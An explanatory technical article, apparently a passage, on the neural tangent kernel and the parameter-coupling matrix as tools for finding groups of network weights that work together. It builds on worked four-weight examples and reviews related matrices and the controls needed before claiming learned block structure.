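# The neural tangent kernel and the parameter-coupling matrix as tools for finding weights that function together

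## What are the neural tangent kernel and the parameter-coupling matrix?

The neural tangent kernel and the parameter-coupling matrix are square matrices that describe how a neural network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Both are calculated by multiplying the same first derivatives together, but in different ways. The kernel compares inputs, and its entry for two inputs is large when the weight changes that affect the output on one also affect it on the other. The coupling matrix compares weights, and its entry for two weights is large when changing either one has similar effects on the outputs across a set of inputs.

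*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel to explain how very wide networks learn. The parameter-coupling matrix was already in use under other names, mostly in statistics and optimisation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network carries out. Some researchers in the field now use the kernel to look for features in trained networks, or propose using the parameter-coupling matrix to find groups of weights that function together.

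### Weights, gradients and the Jacobian

A neural network is a function that turns an input (an image, a sentence, a pair of numbers) into one or more output numbers. What the function does depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that multiply and combine signals on their way through the network. Here, the weights also include biases, the constants that a layer adds. θ is the list of all the weights, and P is the number of weights, which may be four in a teaching example but is in the hundreds of millions for even a small language model.

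Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the quantity rises when that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss and moves every weight a small step against its slope. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

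Each output of the network on each input also has a gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, J. With N inputs and C outputs, J has NC rows and P columns, and the entry for output c, input x_i and weight p is the derivative ∂f_c(x_i)/∂θ_p. If the weights change by a small vector δ, the outputs change by approximately Jδ.

J gets large quickly. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that storing J at ordinary 32-bit precision would take 40,000 gigabytes for a language model with 100 million weights, 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs.

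### Two products of the same table

The inner product of two lists of equal length is what results from multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. It is large and positive when the lists point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. Taking inner products between all the rows of J gives one matrix, and taking them between all the columns gives the other:

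```
K = J Jᵀ      size NC × NC     (rows with rows: compares inputs)
G = Jᵀ J      size P × P       (columns with columns: compares weights)
```

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. In machine learning, a kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs by describing each with a list of features and taking the inner product of the two lists. For K, the features of an input are the slopes of the output with respect to every weight. "Empirical" means that the kernel is computed on an actual finite network. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses the term because such a kernel depends on the particular random draw of the weights, unlike the idealised kernel of an infinitely wide network.

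G is the parameter-coupling matrix. Its entry for weights p and q is the sum, over all inputs and outputs, of the output's slope with respect to p times its slope with respect to q.

A network with four weights and a single output shows both matrices whole. It takes an input with two coordinates, x = (x1, x2), and computes

```
f(x) = w2·w1·x1 + v2·v1·x2
```

with weights (w1, w2, v1, v2) = (2, 1, 1, 3). The first coordinate travels through w1 and then w2, the second through v1 and then v2. The slope with respect to w1 is w2·x1, the slope with respect to w2 is w1·x1, and likewise for the other pair. On the inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) this gives

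```
          w1  w2  v1  v2
J =   a (  1   2   0   0 )
      b (  0   0   3   1 )

K =      a   b          G =      w1  w2  v1  v2
    a (  5   0 )            w1 (  1   2   0   0 )
    b (  0  10 )            w2 (  2   4   0   0 )
                            v1 (  0   0   9   3 )
                            v2 (  0   0   3   1 )
```

K is diagonal because no weight affects both outputs. G has two square blocks, one for each path through the network, and zeros everywhere else. (What a block of this sort does and doesn't establish about a network is a harder matter than this example suggests.)

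The off-diagonal entries of G determine how the effect of changing two weights together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For any small change δ, δᵀGδ equals the squared length of Jδ, which is the total squared movement of the outputs to first order. Raising w1 alone by a small ε gives a squared movement of ε², and raising w2 alone by ε gives 4ε². Raising both gives 9ε², which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 4ε², twice the coupling of 2 between them. Raising w1 and v1 together gives exactly the sum of their separate effects, 10ε², because their coupling is zero.

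### One spectrum, two faces

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is how much the matrix stretches it. K and G have different sizes and compare different things, but they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose d is an eigenvector of K with nonzero eigenvalue λ, so that JJᵀd = λd. Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives G(Jᵀd) = λ(Jᵀd), so Jᵀd is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue.

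The singular value decomposition gives the fuller picture. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each built from one direction on the row side and one on the column side:

```
J = Σ_k  s_k · d_k · p_kᵀ
```

The d_k are lists of length NC, all of length one and at right angles to each other; the p_k are lists of length P with the same property; the singular values s_k are positive numbers. Substituting this into the two products makes the cross terms vanish and leaves

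```
K = Σ_k  s_k² · d_k · d_kᵀ
G = Σ_k  s_k² · p_k · p_kᵀ
```

so both matrices have the eigenvalues s_k², with eigenvectors d_k for K and p_k for G. Each singular direction therefore has one face in the data and one in the weights. Moving the weights along p_k changes the outputs in the pattern d_k, by s_k for each unit of movement, and to first order it changes them in no other way.

In the four-weight network, the larger eigenvalue is 10. Its data face is (0, 1), which is input b alone, and its weight face is (0, 0, 3, 1)/√10, which lies entirely in v1 and v2. The other eigenvalue is 5. Its data face is input a alone, and its weight face is (1, 2, 0, 0)/√5. The diagonals of K and G each sum to 15, because the sum of a matrix's diagonal equals the sum of its eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues are equal, their directions are not unique. If both were 5, any rotated mixture of the two directions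 would serve equally well, and a mixture would spread over all four weights.

G has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as J has rows, which leaves two directions with eigenvalue zero in the example. One of them is (2, −1, 0, 0). Raising w1 by 2ε and lowering w2 by ε leaves the product w2·w1, and therefore the output on a, unchanged to first order. Networks with many more weights than data points have a great many such directions, none of which appear in K.

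### The sum over inputs, and the sum over outputs

Because G adds up contributions from rows of J, it splits into one matrix per input. Write J_i for the rows that belong to input i. Then

```
G = Σ_i G_i,     G_i = J_iᵀ J_i
```

In the example, G_a is the upper-left block with zeros elsewhere, and G_b is the lower-right block with zeros elsewhere. A researcher can add up the G_i over a chosen subset of inputs, called a context, to get the coupling in that context. Restricting K to a subset of inputs is less simple, because it means removing the rows and columns for all the other inputs.

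The name "parameter-coupling matrix" comes from this decomposition and is not an established term. Fruit of Preterition, a personal research blog, used it in 2026 notes for the individual G_i ("per-datapoint parameter-coupling matrices") and described G itself as a coupling operator that measures how strongly two parameters respond together across a dataset. The notes are informal proposals for a method. They also describe the singular directions as having a data-face and a parameter-face, which is ordinary linear algebra and doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal.

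They define K as an N × N table in which the outputs have been added together, and then claim that it shares its spectrum with G. This is true with a single output, but not always with several. For example, suppose there is one input and two outputs, each governed by its own weight with slope 1. G is then the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 1, while the summed kernel is the single number 2, so only the totals of the eigenvalues agree. The full NC × NC kernel has eigenvalues that match those of G.

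The same choice is easy to overlook in software. The Neural Tangents function *neural_tangents.empirical_ntk_fn* computes the empirical kernel and by default sums over the last axis of the output, a shortcut justified for infinitely wide networks. Its documentation recommends turning off this setting and a related one to get precise results for a single finite network. Lin uses both a separate N × N kernel for each output and the flattened NC × NC kernel, whose eigenvectors are not interchangeable with those of the separate kernels.

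### Where the kernel came from

K appears as soon as one asks what a single step of gradient descent does to the outputs. Let r be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the squared loss, ½ times the sum of (output − target)², r is simply the list of errors, output minus target. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Jᵀr, so one step changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. Multiplying by J gives the change in the outputs:

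```
change in weights  =  −η Jᵀ r
change in outputs  ≈  J · (−η Jᵀ r)  =  −η K r
```

To first order, K and the errors are enough to predict how the outputs will change, without using the weights directly. The entry of K for two inputs determines how far an error on one shifts the output on the other.

The four-weight network begins with f(a) = 2 and f(b) = 3. Suppose the targets are 3 and 4, so that both errors are −1, and let η be 0.1. The formula predicts that f(a) rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and f(b) by 0.1 × 10 = 1, to 2.5 and 4.0. The actual step changes the weights to (2.1, 1.2, 1.3, 3.1), which gives f(a) = 2.52 and f(b) = 4.03. These values are slightly higher than predicted because the approximation drops the second-order terms.

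Now suppose K stays the same throughout training. Each step then multiplies the errors by (I − ηK), where I is the identity matrix, and the total effect of all the steps is a geometric series. For a small enough learning rate and an invertible K the series converges, and the fully trained network computes

```
f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (y − f₀(X))
```

X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets and f₀ for the network before training. K(x, X) contains the kernel values between a new input x and each training input. The formula is kernel regression, a method much older than the neural tangent kernel. It adds to the initial prediction on x a weighted sum of the corrections that the training points needed, with weights set by similarity. For the input (2, 1) in the example, the initial output is 7, the kernel values with a and b are both 10, and the formula gives 7 + 10/5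 + 10/10 = 10. The network also outputs 10 once it has fitted both targets, but only because it is linear in its input, so its outputs on a and b determine its output on every input.

When K is constant, each training step multiplies the part of the error along the eigenvector d_k by (1 − η·s_k²), so errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. Jacot and colleagues computed the top three eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network of width 10,000, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector is almost a constant function, so such a network corrects the overall level of its output about forty times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another. They took this as an argument for stopping training early, before the network starts to fit the slower directions, which are typically noisier.

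K does not stay constant in general, because J depends on the weights. The main results of Jacot and colleagues concern a limit in which it does. They considered fully connected networks with random starting weights and a factor of one over the square root of the width in each layer, and let the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. Their first theorem is that K at the start then converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. It obeys a recursion over layers:

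```
Θ_(L+1)(x, x′) = Θ_L(x, x′) · Σ̇_(L+1)(x, x′) + Σ_(L+1)(x, x′)
```

Θ_L is the limiting kernel of a network of depth L. Σ is the covariance of the outputs of random networks on the two inputs, and Σ̇ is the corresponding average with the nonlinearity replaced by its derivative. The first term comes from the weights of all the layers below the last, and the second comes from the weights of the last layer. The other theorem is that in the same limit K keeps this value during training, over any fixed stretch of time in which the total push on the network remains bounded. Least-squares training meets this condition.

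### When the regression formula is exact

A wide network can learn while its kernel stays nearly constant because many tiny weight changes add up. Each weight's change shrinks toward zero as the width grows, so the slopes that determine the kernel barely change, but there are so many weights that their combined effect on the output does not vanish. In an experiment on a four-layer network, Jacot and colleagues compared the kernel at the start of training with the kernel after 200 steps. It had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

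Lee and colleagues turned the limit into a statement about finite networks. They compared a network with its linearised model, the first-order Taylor approximation

```
f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + J(x) · (θ − θ₀)
```

taken around the starting weights θ₀. The linearised model has a constant kernel by construction, so the regression formula holds for it exactly under the squared loss. For hidden layers of width n, they proved that the outputs of the real network stay within a distance of order 1/√n of the linearised outputs for the whole of training, with probability close to one. The proof assumes a fixed training set, inputs of bounded size, a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalue, and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where the two λ's are that kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. They also found that a finite network's own starting kernel predicted its training better than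 the idealised infinite-width kernel, because the random variation between a finite kernel and its limit is larger than the drift of the kernel in training.

Width is not the root of the matter, according to Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They named this kind of training lazy: the weights follow nearly the same path as those of the linearised model until training ends. Their criterion for the squared loss is that

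```
‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²
```

should be far below one. The first factor is the distance from the starting outputs to the targets. Df stands for the first derivatives and D²f for the second, each measured by the largest effect it can have. In words, training is lazy when the network can reach its targets before its slopes have time to change. The four-weight network comes out at √2 × 1/10, or about 0.14, which is small without being negligible, and fits with the slight overshoot in the step computed above.

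Chizat and colleagues then showed that almost any differentiable model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the outputs differ from those of the linearised model by the same order. Wide networks are lazy under the usual mathematical conventions because those conventions include such a scaling, so width alone is not enough to make a network lazy. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, multiplying the output by 1/√m leads to laziness as m grows. If the factor is 1/m instead, the argument no longer implies laziness, and the training dynamics approach a different limit in which the features change.

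### Using the kernel on a trained network

Interpretability researchers compute K at the end of training, usually on networks that were never lazy. The one-step relation, in which the outputs change by −ηKr, holds for any differentiable network at any point in training, provided that K is computed from the current weights and the step is small. K at the final weights therefore correctly describes how the finished network would respond to a little more training. The regression formula also requires K to stay constant throughout training. This condition fails in a network that has undergone feature learning, because the kernel changes as new internal representations form. A separate literature studies empirically how much K changes in practice.

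Neither claim implies that the eigenvectors of K at the final weights correspond to the features a network uses, or that the blocks of G correspond to its working parts. Lin looks for features in this way, but states that the networks studied are outside the lazy regime and calls the approach a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture". That description seems right, because the theory of infinitely wide networks makes K a natural object to examine, but the evidence has to come from experiments on trained networks.

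### Older relatives of G

Researchers in optimisation and statistics studied matrices like G long before the neural tangent kernel was named, and many of their results also apply to G. These matrices differ in what comes between Jᵀ and J, or in what is added to the product. In the table, r_i is the gradient of the loss on input i with respect to the outputs, B_i is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the outputs, and ḡ is the average of the per-example gradients J_iᵀr_i.

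| Matrix | Formula | What it adds to G |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-coupling matrix G | Σ_i J_iᵀ J_i | nothing |
| Gauss-Newton matrix | Σ_i J_iᵀ B_i J_i | the curvature of the loss |
| Fisher matrix | (1/N) Σ_i J_iᵀ F_i J_i | the model's own uncertainty about the label, F_i |
| Loss Hessian | Σ_i J_iᵀ B_i J_i + Σ_i Σ_c r_ic ∇²f_c(x_i) | curvature, and a residual term |
| Covariance of per-example gradients | (1/N) Σ_i J_iᵀ r_i r_iᵀ J_i − ḡ ḡᵀ | weighting by the errors, and centring |

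For the squared loss, B_i is the identity matrix, and the Gauss-Newton matrix is G itself. Other losses reweight the outputs, which can change the order of the eigenvalues. Suppose the four-weight network were a yes-or-no classifier whose output goes through the logistic function to give a probability p. The curvature of the usual loss is then p(1 − p), which is about 0.105 on input a and 0.045 on input b, where p is closer to 0 or 1. The matrix keeps its two blocks, but their eigenvalues change from 5 and 10 to roughly 0.52 and 0.45, which reverses their order. Inputs for which p is very close to 0 or 1 contribute almost nothing to the Gauss-Newton matrix, even if their slopes are steep.

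The Fisher matrix applies when the network's output defines a probability distribution over labels. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, defines it as the average, over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own distribution, of the gradient of the log-probability, written as a column, times the same gradient written as a row. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) uses the chain rule to write the Fisher matrix with J on the outside and F_i in the middle. F_i is the same average over labels for input i, but with gradients taken with respect to the outputs instead of the weights. If the output is the mean of a bell curve with variance one, F_i is the identity and the Fisher matrix is G/N. For common classification losses, F_i equals B_i, which is why Martens describes the Fisher matrix as very often equivalent to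 the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix.

The link between this matrix and the tangent kernel appeared in the literature almost as soon as the kernel did. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) studied the Fisher matrix through a smaller "dual" matrix, which has one row per data point and the same nonzero eigenvalues. This dual is K divided by the number of data points. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) described it as essentially the same as the neural tangent kernel. *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (2021) uses the correspondence in practice and extends it to general losses by inserting F_i. In *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of random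 weights. They expressed the relation as a linear transformation and derived concrete forms for the kernel's leading eigenfunctions.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, so it measures the curvature of the loss. It equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G plus a residual term, which is the sum of each output's second derivatives multiplied by that output's error. With targets of 3 and 4, both errors in the running example are −1. The second derivative of f(a) with respect to w1 and w2 is 1, so the Hessian entry for that pair is 2 − 1 = 1, half the value in G. The entry for v1 and v2 falls from 3 to 2. When the errors reach zero, the residual term vanishes, and for the squared loss the Hessian then equals G up to the factor N that comes from averaging. *TorchNTK* (2022), a paper on a software library for computing tangent kernels, states this result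 in terms of the Fisher matrix. For models that output probabilities, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) says that the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one. When the fit is poor, both G and the Fisher matrix can differ substantially from the Hessian.

The last related matrix uses the gradient of the loss on each example instead of the gradient of the output. This gradient is J_iᵀr_i, so inputs with large errors count for more. When the gradients are not centred and the loss is a negative log-probability, the matrix is called the empirical Fisher, because it uses the labels in the training set, whereas the true Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model. Martens considers it much less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient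 Descent* (2019) argues that the matrix is not guaranteed to capture useful second-order information, and that optimisers built on it may succeed because they adapt to gradient noise.

Centring subtracts the average gradient and leaves the scatter around it, which is the noise that arises from training on small random batches. An earlier post on Fruit of Preterition describes this covariance as the tangent kernel with its mean removed. That is correct when all the errors are equal. When they differ, the formula in the post omits the weighting by r_i, although the post itself writes the per-example gradient as J_iᵀr_i a few lines before. In the four-weight network the errors are equal, and the covariance is

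```
         w1      w2      v1      v2
w1     0.25    0.50   −0.75   −0.25
w2     0.50    1.00   −1.50   −0.50
v1    −0.75   −1.50    2.25    0.75
v2    −0.25   −0.50    0.75    0.25
```

The covariance matrix doesn't have G's two blocks. The two paths share no weights and no inputs, yet every weight in one has a negative entry with every weight in the other, only because subtracting the average gradient makes each example's centered gradient depend on the other example. Two examples are an extreme case. In a larger dataset, the effect depends on how large the average gradient is compared with the scatter. The covariance matrix also weights examples by their errors, and more data doesn't reduce the effect of that weighting. Once the network fits both targets exactly, every per-example gradient is zero, so the whole covariance matrix is zero, while G keeps its two blocks.

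## What does a block in the parameter-coupling matrix mean?

A block in G is a set of weights that couple strongly to one another and weakly, or not at all, to the rest. With the weights listed in a suitable order, it appears as a square on the diagonal. The two blocks in the four-weight network match its two paths exactly, but the mathematics supports a weaker interpretation of a block than "a part of the network with its own function". The difference is easiest to see in the zeros outside the blocks.

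### What a zero means

The coupling between two weights is the sum of the products of their slopes over the chosen inputs and outputs. When this sum is zero, the effects of small changes to the two weights are uncorrelated over those inputs and outputs, although this differs slightly from the usual statistical correlation because no averages are subtracted. If every coupling between two groups of weights is zero, the total squared change in the outputs from small changes to both groups equals the sum of the totals from changing each group alone, as it did for w1 and v1.

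An entry of G is zero when no output on any input responds to both weights, because every product in its sum is then zero. It is also zero when positive and negative products cancel. Summing the absolute values of the products would distinguish the two cases.

The weights may still interact in either case. Two weights interact, in the ordinary sense, when the value of one changes the effect of the other, which second derivatives measure. Suppose w2 in the four-weight network were 0 instead of 1. Changing w1 would then have no effect on the output, so w1's slope would be zero on every input, and so would its coupling with w2. But the network multiplies w1 by w2, so the effect of changing w2 would still depend on the value of w1. G doesn't show this interaction because it contains only first derivatives.

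### The same weights on different data

The opposite mistake is to take a nonzero coupling as evidence that two weights interact. The four-weight network had zeros between its paths on the inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Adding a third input, c = (1, 1), whose gradient is (1, 2, 3, 1), gives

```
G on a, b, c  =        w1  w2  v1  v2
                  w1 (  2   4   3   1 )
                  w2 (  4   8   6   2 )
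                  v1 (  3   6  18   6 )
                  v2 (  1   2   6   2 )
```

The cross-block between the paths now contains 3, 1, 6 and 2. The network hasn't changed, and the paths are still independent, because the effect of w1 or w2 on the output doesn't depend on v1 or v2 for any input.

Adding a fourth input, d = (1, −1), makes the cross-block zero again. The gradient at d is (1, 2, −3, −1), so d contributes −3, −1, −6 and −2 to the cross-block, which exactly cancels the contribution of c.

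Normalised coupling shows what is going on. It is the entry of G divided by the square root of the product of the two weights' diagonal entries, usually taken in absolute value, so it runs from 0 to 1. For any weight in the first path and any weight in the second, it works out as

```
| Σ x1·x2 |  /  √( Σ x1² · Σ x2² )
```

with each sum running over the inputs. This is 1/2 for a, b and c, and zero once d joins them. The weights have dropped out of the formula, so the cross-block measures only how the two input coordinates vary together in the dataset.

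The cross-block still describes a real dependence in training, which arises because the two paths share an output on shared inputs. On input c, a change in one path can offset a change in the other. For example, raising w1 by 0.3 and lowering v1 by 0.1 leaves f(c) at 5. If training includes c, the same error drives updates to both paths, and an update to one changes the error that remains for the other.

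### Which outputs, and which inputs

The cross-block also depends on which numbers count as outputs. Suppose a researcher treats the two paths as separate outputs, f1 = w2·w1·x1 and f2 = v2·v1·x2, instead of using their sum. Input c then contributes two rows to the Jacobian, (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1). No weight affects both outputs, so the cross-block is zero on every dataset, while the entries within each path stay the same. For a classifier, G computed from all the class scores can therefore have blocks that G computed from a single score lacks.

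*Fruit of Preterition* suggests that when a network's coupling matrix looks like a "hairball", some of the apparent disorder might come from adding different contexts together, because G is a sum over inputs. A weight might function with one group of weights when the image is a 3 and with another when it is an 8, in which case the pooled matrix couples it to both. The notes propose sorting the inputs into contexts, computing G in each, and checking whether the blocks become cleaner, but they give no results.

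The test is sensible, but it could mislead in two ways. Pooling inputs can make blocks clearer as well as blur them. In the running example, every normalised coupling is 1 in the context {c} alone and in {d} alone, but the two inputs together give two perfect blocks. The number of rows also affects the couplings. With one input and one output, G comes from a single gradient, so every pair of weights with nonzero slopes has a normalised coupling of 1. Two weights with unrelated, randomly signed slopes over n rows typically have a normalised coupling of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred rows. A small context will therefore look more tightly coupled than a large one just because it has fewer rows, so a fair comparison needs random subsets of the same size.

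### Blocks among outputs

Blocks in K, rather than in G, have an exact meaning for learning. Toussaint defined both matrices in *On model selection and the disability of neural networks to decompose tasks* (2002), sixteen years before Jacot and colleagues named the neural tangent kernel. He called K the "functional metric" and G the "parameter metric", and was studying when a network can learn one thing without disturbing another.

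Toussaint lists every output on every possible input as a separate component of the function, so that K_ab determines how far a training step on component a moves component b. If training picks components at random, the changes in two components b and c across many steps have the covariance

```
C_bc  =  4α² Σ_a p(a) · K_ba · K_ca · (error on a)²  −  (mean change in b) · (mean change in c)
```

where α is the learning rate and p(a) is the probability of training on a. Toussaint assumes that the product of the means is zero. The remaining sum is then zero for every pair of components drawn from two different sets, whatever the errors, exactly when K is a block matrix with those sets as its blocks. Learning then splits into independent parts.

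The assumption about the means is strong, since components in different blocks can both have a nonzero average change. Even without it, if K has two blocks, a step on any target in one block leaves every output in the other unchanged to first order. This holds only at the current weights, and K may lose its blocks during training.

Blocks in K and blocks in G are easy to confuse because the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but either can occur without the other. On the inputs c and d, the four-weight network has

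```
K =      c    d          G =      w1  w2  v1  v2
    c ( 15   −5 )            w1 (  2   4   0   0 )
    d ( −5   15 )            w2 (  4   8   0   0 )
                             v1 (  0   0  18   6 )
                             v2 (  0   0   6   2 )
```

G separates the two paths, but training on c disturbs the output on d. The sum of the two outputs depends only on w1 and w2, and their difference depends only on v1 and v2, so these are the quantities that separate. The reverse can also happen, where K separates the outputs but G does not separate the weights. For example, if two weights p and q produce the outputs p + q and 2p − 2q, the outputs' gradients, (1, 1) and (2, −2), are at right angles. K is therefore diagonal, and either output can learn without disturbing the other. But G has 5 on the diagonal and −3 off it, so the weights have a normalised coupling of 0.6.

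A stronger condition, that the Jacobian itself splits, guarantees blocks in both matrices. Each weight then affects the outputs in only one set. Toussaint's example is a model made of separate experts, each with its own weights and its own share of the inputs. If the mechanism that assigns inputs to experts also learns, the blocks are no longer completely separate.

Toussaint tested the idea by training two tiny networks, each with three inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, to map the pattern 110 to +1 and 010 to −1. Training switched between the patterns every 100 steps. The standard network partly forgot one pattern while learning the other, at a rate that the first-order formula predicted well. In the other network, the hidden neurons competed for activation through a softmax, which makes their activities sum to one. This network forgot very little, and its kernel entry between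 the two patterns was much smaller than in the standard network.

Toussaint also compared the two networks at a million random settings of the weights, with no training. In the standard network, the kernel entry between the patterns followed a bell-shaped distribution centred near 1.5. In the competitive network, it clustered around 0 and 1, and fell below 0.1 more than a tenth of the time. Toussaint concluded that feed-forward networks in general are badly suited to dividing up tasks. One small architecture and two patterns that share an active input are weak evidence for such a broad claim. But the comparison shows that a network's design can make near-zero entries likely before any training.

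### Blocks that the architecture supplies

The same is true among weights, on a much larger scale. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, studied why the loss Hessian of a network is often nearly block-diagonal, with one block for each neuron's incoming weights. They plotted the Hessian of a network with 8 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, one for each class in the CIFAR-100 image dataset, and found 108 blocks at random initialisation, before any training.

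They then replaced the images with Gaussian noise and assigned the labels at random, using 500 input dimensions and 500 classes. The blocks within each layer were there from the start of training until it converged, under both the squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. These data contain no relation between inputs and labels beyond chance, so the blocks can't reflect a solution to a meaningful task.

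Dong and colleagues attribute the blocks within layers to a "static force" from the architecture, and their formulas show how it works. In a network with one hidden layer, let w_i be the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, and v_ci the weight from that neuron to output c. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which pass positive signals on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Within a layer of this network, no output has a second derivative in the weights, except exactly where a ReLU switches on or off. The residual term in the Hessian therefore vanishes there, and for the squared loss their formulas apply to G as well, up to a constant factor. The couplings between the incoming weights of neurons i and j are

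```
G(w_i, w_j)  =  ( Σ_c v_ci · v_cj )  ×  ( Σ_n x_n · x_nᵀ )
```

where n runs only over the inputs that activate both neurons. The first factor measures how similar the two neurons' outgoing weights are. At random initialisation its terms have random signs and largely cancel, whereas for i = j they are squares and all add up. The cross-blocks are therefore smaller than the diagonal blocks by a factor of roughly 1/√C, where C is the number of outputs. With 100 classes that is about 0.1. With the 32,000 outputs of the language model Llama 2 it would be about 0.006, if the result carried over to a network of that kind.

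In the output layer, weights leading to different outputs have exactly zero coupling in G on any data, because each output depends only on its own row of weights. Cross-entropy couples them, because the class probabilities must sum to one. With C classes, each probability starts near 1/C, so the blocks between different outputs start out smaller than the diagonal blocks by a factor of about C − 1.

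Dong and colleagues proved versions of these results for linear models and networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs and random weights, with the number of examples and the input dimension growing to infinity in proportion. The predicted decay with C appeared in simulations. They also varied the number of clusters in the input data and found blocks for every number of clusters with 500 classes, but for none with 2 classes.

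This contradicts Collobert's 2004 explanation, which attributed the blocks to cross-entropy. Collobert reasoned that the loss contributes a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, and that this factor shrinks as the network improves. Dong and colleagues point out that with two classes this factor also multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it can't explain why they differ from the rest. Their theory has a gap too, because Collobert found blocks under cross-entropy with only two classes, which a large number of classes can't explain.

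Because of the second factor in the formula, the normalised coupling of two incoming weights in one neuron's block is the correlation between the two inputs they multiply, over the examples that activate the neuron. This correlation is again computed without subtracting averages. If the inputs are pixels, weights on neighbouring pixels will couple strongly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The groups found by a method that splits up a neuron's weights may therefore reflect the statistics of the images.

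Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, extends the observations to deeper networks. In a network with four layers of weights and 500 neurons per layer, each layer's Hessian had 500 blocks, one per neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, most weight matrices also had one block per neuron. The query and key matrices, which determine how much one position in a text attends to another, instead had one block per attention head. Zhang attributes this to the heads computing in parallel. Zhang has not checked whether convolutional networks have the same structure.

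Training did change the Hessian entries between layers. Under cross-entropy, they formed regular stripes at the start and faded as the network learned. Dong and colleagues call this a "dynamic force" and attribute it to a term proportional to the network's errors, which shrinks as the fit improves. G has no such term, so this mechanism can't remove couplings between layers from G. In the four-weight network, w1 and w2 are in successive layers, and their coupling on input a is w1·w2. With a target of 3 and the squared loss, their Hessian entry rises from 1 at the start to 3 once the network fits the target. Training therefore doesn't necessarily remove the couplings needed to find groups of weights that function together across layers.

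### What a claim of learned blocks needs

A method that groups a trained transformer's weights into its neurons and attention heads has recovered the model's architecture. To show that training produced a block, a researcher has to compare it with cases where blocks have other causes.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with untrained weights | The wiring, together with the data, produces the block |
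| The same architecture trained on shuffled labels | Any training produces it, whatever the task |
| The trained network on inputs with each coordinate shuffled across examples | Correlations between input coordinates produce it |
| The trained network on random subsets as large as the context | Small contexts produce it |
| The trained network on a fresh sample of inputs | Chance in the first sample produces it |

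Some block structure will nearly always be present, so the comparison has to be of how strong it is. This requires running the same grouping method on every row of the table and comparing the same score, such as the average normalised coupling within groups minus the average between them. Controls with shuffled labels matter as well as those with untrained weights, because training changes the sizes of weights and which neurons are active even when there is nothing systematic to learn.

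Shuffling the inputs can give a baseline well above zero when neither coordinate averages to zero. For a, b and c, the first coordinates are 1, 0, 1 and the second are 0, 1, 1. If we keep the first list fixed and average over all orderings of the second, the normalised coupling between the two paths is 2/3. The value on the actual data was 1/2, which looks substantial on its own but is lower than the average from chance pairing.

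The formula for hidden neurons suggests that learned structure would appear as stronger coupling between neurons. Two neurons couple more strongly than at initialisation if training aligns their outgoing weights or makes them active on the same inputs. A group of weights would be much better evidence of learned structure than another set of blocks matching individual neurons if it spanned several neurons or layers and was absent from both the untrained network and the one trained on shuffled labels. This evidence would still be correlational, as *Fruit of Preterition* acknowledges. The notes call for an intervention that removes the group and checks that the damage is confined to the context in which the group appeared.

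### Rescaling and rotating the weights

All these comparisons assume that individual weights are the right things to group. Describing the same network with a different set of parameters can change G without changing the function the network computes.

Doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves w2·w1 unchanged, so the network's output on every input stays the same. The gradient on a, however, changes from (1, 2, 0, 0) to (0.5, 4, 0, 0). K's entry for a with itself rises from 5 to 16.25, while the entry for b with itself is 10, so gradient descent would now correct errors on a faster than errors on b, rather than more slowly. In G, the diagonal entries for w1 and w2 change from 1 and 4 to 0.25 and 16. The same rescaling is possible at every hidden neuron in a ReLU network, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by that number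 leaves the network's output unchanged.

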